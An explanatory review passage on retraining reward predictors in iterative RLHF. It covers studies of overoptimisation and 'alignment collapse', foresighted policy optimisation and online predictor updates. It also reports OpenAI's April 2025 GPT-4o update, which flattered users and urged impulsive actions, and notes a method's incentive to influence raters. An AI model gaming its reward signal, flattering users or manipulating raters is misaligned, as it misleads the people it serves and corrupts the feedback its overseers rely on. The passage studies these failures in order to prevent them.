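| Predictors | Latest one, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference for small predictors |
| Where the policy starts | Original model, latest policy, or a blend | Original model was the most reliable |

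By the fourth round, using the average or lowest score from all the predictors so far worked nearly as well as pooling the labels when the predictors had 160 million parameters.

Pooling's lead doesn't show that old labels are as useful as new ones, because by the fourth round it used 4,000 labels while the other two options used 1,000 each. In a fairer test of freshness from the same data, a predictor trained only on the fourth round's 1,000 labels did better at large distances than one trained only on the first round's 1,000. That configuration had only four random seeds instead of the usual eight, but the difference was large. The study didn't test 4,000 labels collected all at once on the original model's answers, which would have shown how much of pooling's success came from repeated collection.

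A policy that had already overoptimised didn't recover when it was trained against a better predictor. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reward. Blending the latest policy with the model it had started from helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

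Wolf and colleagues point out that the usual convergence theorem doesn't cover their loop, because a small change in the predictor can lead to a very different policy. Results still improved over the four rounds they ran.

### How retraining can lead a policy astray

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can fail even when every new label is correct. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads by producing the answers that raters label. The predictor, with parameters φ, follows by fitting those labels. Write φ*(θ) for the predictor that results from policy θ, and J(θ, φ) for the policy's average score under predictor φ, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy's score after retraining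 is then J(θ, φ*(θ)), and its slope has two parts:

slope = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Standard RLHF follows only the first part, which treats the predictor as fixed. The second part, the steering term, measures how the policy's current answers will change the scores it receives after the next retraining.

Suppose an answer's value depends only on its warmth, w, and equals 4w − w². People like some warmth but not too much, and w = 2 is best. The predictor can only fit a straight line, k × w. After retraining on answers of warmth w, it learns k = 4 − w, which predicts the value of those answers exactly.

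| Warmth of current answers | True value | Predicted value | Slope k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a warmth of 2, the line still slopes upwards, so standard training makes the answers warmer. With small steps and no penalty, training stops only when warmth reaches 4, where the answers are worth no more than answers with no warmth. A developer who checked the predictor on fresh labels at any stage would find no error.

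The full slope is (4 − w) − w = 4 − 2w, where −w is the steering term. It reaches zero at w = 2, the best amount. A policy that follows this slope does well because, after retraining, the predictor's score for the policy's own answers equals their true value.

Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. In their example with a linear reward predictor, each answer has 50 features, but people care about only three. Standard training changed the other 47 more and more, which raised the predicted reward while the true value fell.

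### A larger predictor or a longer memory

The straight line fails because it can't represent a peak. If the predictor could also learn a coefficient for w², a few answers of different warmth would be enough to determine the whole curve, and standard training would stop at 2.

Gauthier and colleagues found something similar with neural networks. Each answer was a point in ten dimensions, and value had a single peak. When the predictor had two layers of 32 units and was trained on the latest 50 answers, standard training first approached the peak and then drifted away. With layers of 256 units, this collapse largely disappeared.

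Keeping all the earlier answers also let standard training approach the peak, even with the small predictor. Increasing the memory from one answer to 500 didn't reliably help. The experiment added five answers in each of 4,000 rounds, so a memory of 500 covered only the latest 100 rounds, while the full history grew to 20,000 answers.

Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling helped. Developers could therefore try a larger predictor and a longer memory before changing how they train the policy. As before, the value of a given answer never changed, so the old labels did not become outdated.

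### Adding foresight to policy training

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's reward. Calculating that term exactly would require inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, so they simplify it. For a predictor trained with squared error, the policy maximises

r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where r is the predicted value of an answer, U is its true value, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how much training on the answer would move its own score. If the predictor overrates an answer, a correct label will lower its score later, so the method lowers it now.

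Suppose answer A has a predicted value of 3 and a true value of 1, while answer B has 2 for both, and ‖∇r‖² is 1. Standard training favours A. With γ = 1, A scores 3 − 2 = 1 and B still scores 2, so the method favours B. The corrected score equals the true value here because the formula uses U directly, but a developer who knew U for every answer wouldn't need a reward predictor.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore have a second version of the method, which replaces U with the change in an answer's score after the latest retraining. If retraining lowered A's score from 3.4 to 3, the method treats 3 as still too high. This needs no extra labels. In their language-model experiment, the method was right 93% of the time about whether the predictor was too confident in an answer.

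When people provide the feedback, U can only be what they report. If raters like flattery more than the predictor currently estimates, the correction gives flattering answers a bonus, because labelling them will raise their score. Accounting for the next retraining thus moves the policy toward answers that raters will favor, which is useful if their ratings are right. But if raters can be misled or their preferences can change, it also strengthens the policy's incentive to influence them.

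### Testing foresight on TruthfulQA

For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the method trained it to imitate the highest-scoring one. The predictor was a smaller language model in which only the last layer could change. A frozen copy of the Llama model was the oracle that supplied preferences.

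Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle help against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without oracle help against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
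| FPO with oracle help against FPO without it | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A developer could use only the version without oracle help, and the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value is 0.029 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 on a two-sided test. Each method also had only one training run, so the test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between runs.

The 63.2% result is statistically much stronger but harder to interpret. The oracle rated an answer by the average probability that the frozen Llama model gave to its words, so it favoured answers that the starting model was likely to write. FPO with oracle help used these ratings for all eight candidates, while standard RLHF received a label only for the one it picked. The extra ratings may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting model. To test this, the researchers could have also compared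 the untrained model and a version that simply picked the candidate with the best oracle rating.

The theory also assumes that the predictor's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best predictor for each policy. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points in the ten-dimensional experiment, and it failed at all of them. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. That is reassuring for a small network, but it doesn't show that the correction is accurate for a large language model.

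### Updating the predictor at every step

Retraining in rounds leaves the predictor out of date in between. Several methods from 2026 update it throughout policy training instead.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward predictor on simulated choices and updating the policy. It reports that earlier online algorithms "tank" after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate can prevent this but makes the final policy worse. A small change to the policy update prevented it without that drawback. Continually collecting new labels is therefore not enough to keep training stable.

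In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two answers by writing a critique and then choosing one. Such a model can choose correctly for bad reasons, so a second predictor scores the critique itself. The labels for this predictor come from comparing the critique with one that a person wrote about the same two answers. A language model can make that comparison for any new critique, so the team could reuse the human critiques to update the second predictor at every step, without asking people to write more.

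They measured the predictor's accuracy by its agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison of the critiques. When they froze the predictor, its accuracy gradually fell as training changed the critiques. The updated version started at about the same accuracy and stayed there. The whole method made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter model. The method would go wrong if people no longer agreed with the old human critiques.

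In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the predictor without new human input. In their method, SAVE, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and the predictor scores them. An extra part of the predictor estimates the average score for that prompt. The predictor then trains on labels that mark answers clearly above the average as good and those clearly below it as bad. The table gives the predictor's average accuracy on six benchmarks when the policy was Qwen3-4B.

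| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE with a changing policy | 77.3% |

The changing policy seems to supply more useful examples, although its advantage over a frozen one was only 0.3 points with a different policy model. The benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, so they don't measure the predictor's accuracy on what the policy writes now. Some indirect evidence of that accuracy is that a new policy trained with the improved predictor had a win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% with the original predictor. An automatic judge decided those wins, and the models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

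SAVE can make a predictor more consistent, but it can't detect a change in what people want. If users have grown tired of long answers and the predictor still scores them above average, SAVE will label them as good and train the predictor to score them higher.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method, R2M, gives the predictor access to the policy's internal states so that scores can adjust as the policy changes, but those states contain no new information about users. In the AlpacaEval 2 comparison, adding R2M raised the win rate from 51.7% to 52.0%.

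### When a frozen predictor stays accurate

Some predictors may not need constant updates. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems using a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The judge, which their company built, is based on a 27-billion-parameter model. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it.

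Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers, and the researchers checked each against the correct result. When a well-calibrated judge gives answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. The judge's average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's next-word probabilities. Throughout training, the judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the estimates would have risen above the true accuracy.

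The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% reached by training on the correct answers. The conditions were favourable because the judge was far larger than the policy, the training run was short and the answers to the questions didn't depend on personal taste.

The judge did worse when the problems changed. In another run, the researchers used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A similar shift could occur if users learned that a chatbot handles easy tasks well and started giving it harder ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which would take far fewer resources than training a new predictor.

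The choice of prompts for collecting new labels therefore matters. New comparisons on the old prompts can train the predictor on the policy's latest answers, but they don't cover what users have started to ask.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

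OpenAI initially thought that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' ratings. The company believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

New feedback didn't reveal the update's sycophancy before launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, more ratings from them will show the same tendency.

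OpenAI's account doesn't show users adapting. The company published no measurements of changes in how people rated a given answer or in what they asked for, and only a few days passed between the launch and the rollback. The simplest reading is that the policy moved towards answers that users already tended to rate highly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how users' interactions evolve over time, but that describes a gap in the training method rather than an observed change in users.

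Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings could reveal regret that users feel only after giving a thumbs-up. But by then users have also had time to get used to the model, so a rise in satisfaction could mean that the model has improved or that they have come to like what it does.
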